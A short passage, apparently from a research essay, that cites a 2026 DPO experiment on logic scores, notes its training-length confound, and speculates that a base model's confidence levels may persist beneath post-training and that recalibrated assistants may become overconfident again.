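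Preference training also provides some evidence. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) compared models trained with DPO for 200 steps at β = 0.01 with models that had 200 steps at β = 0.02 first. The models with the extra stage ended with worse logic scores (−0.12 against +0.29, averaged over five runs). But they had trained for twice as long, so the extra steps could explain the difference instead of the higher β.

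None of these studies measured confidence, but if traces of pretraining survive post-training in the same way, an assistant could keep some of its base model's credences even when its outputs no longer show them. Similarly, an assistant retrained until its confidence matches the base model's might still carry the effects of post-training, and could become overconfident again after less training than it took the first time.
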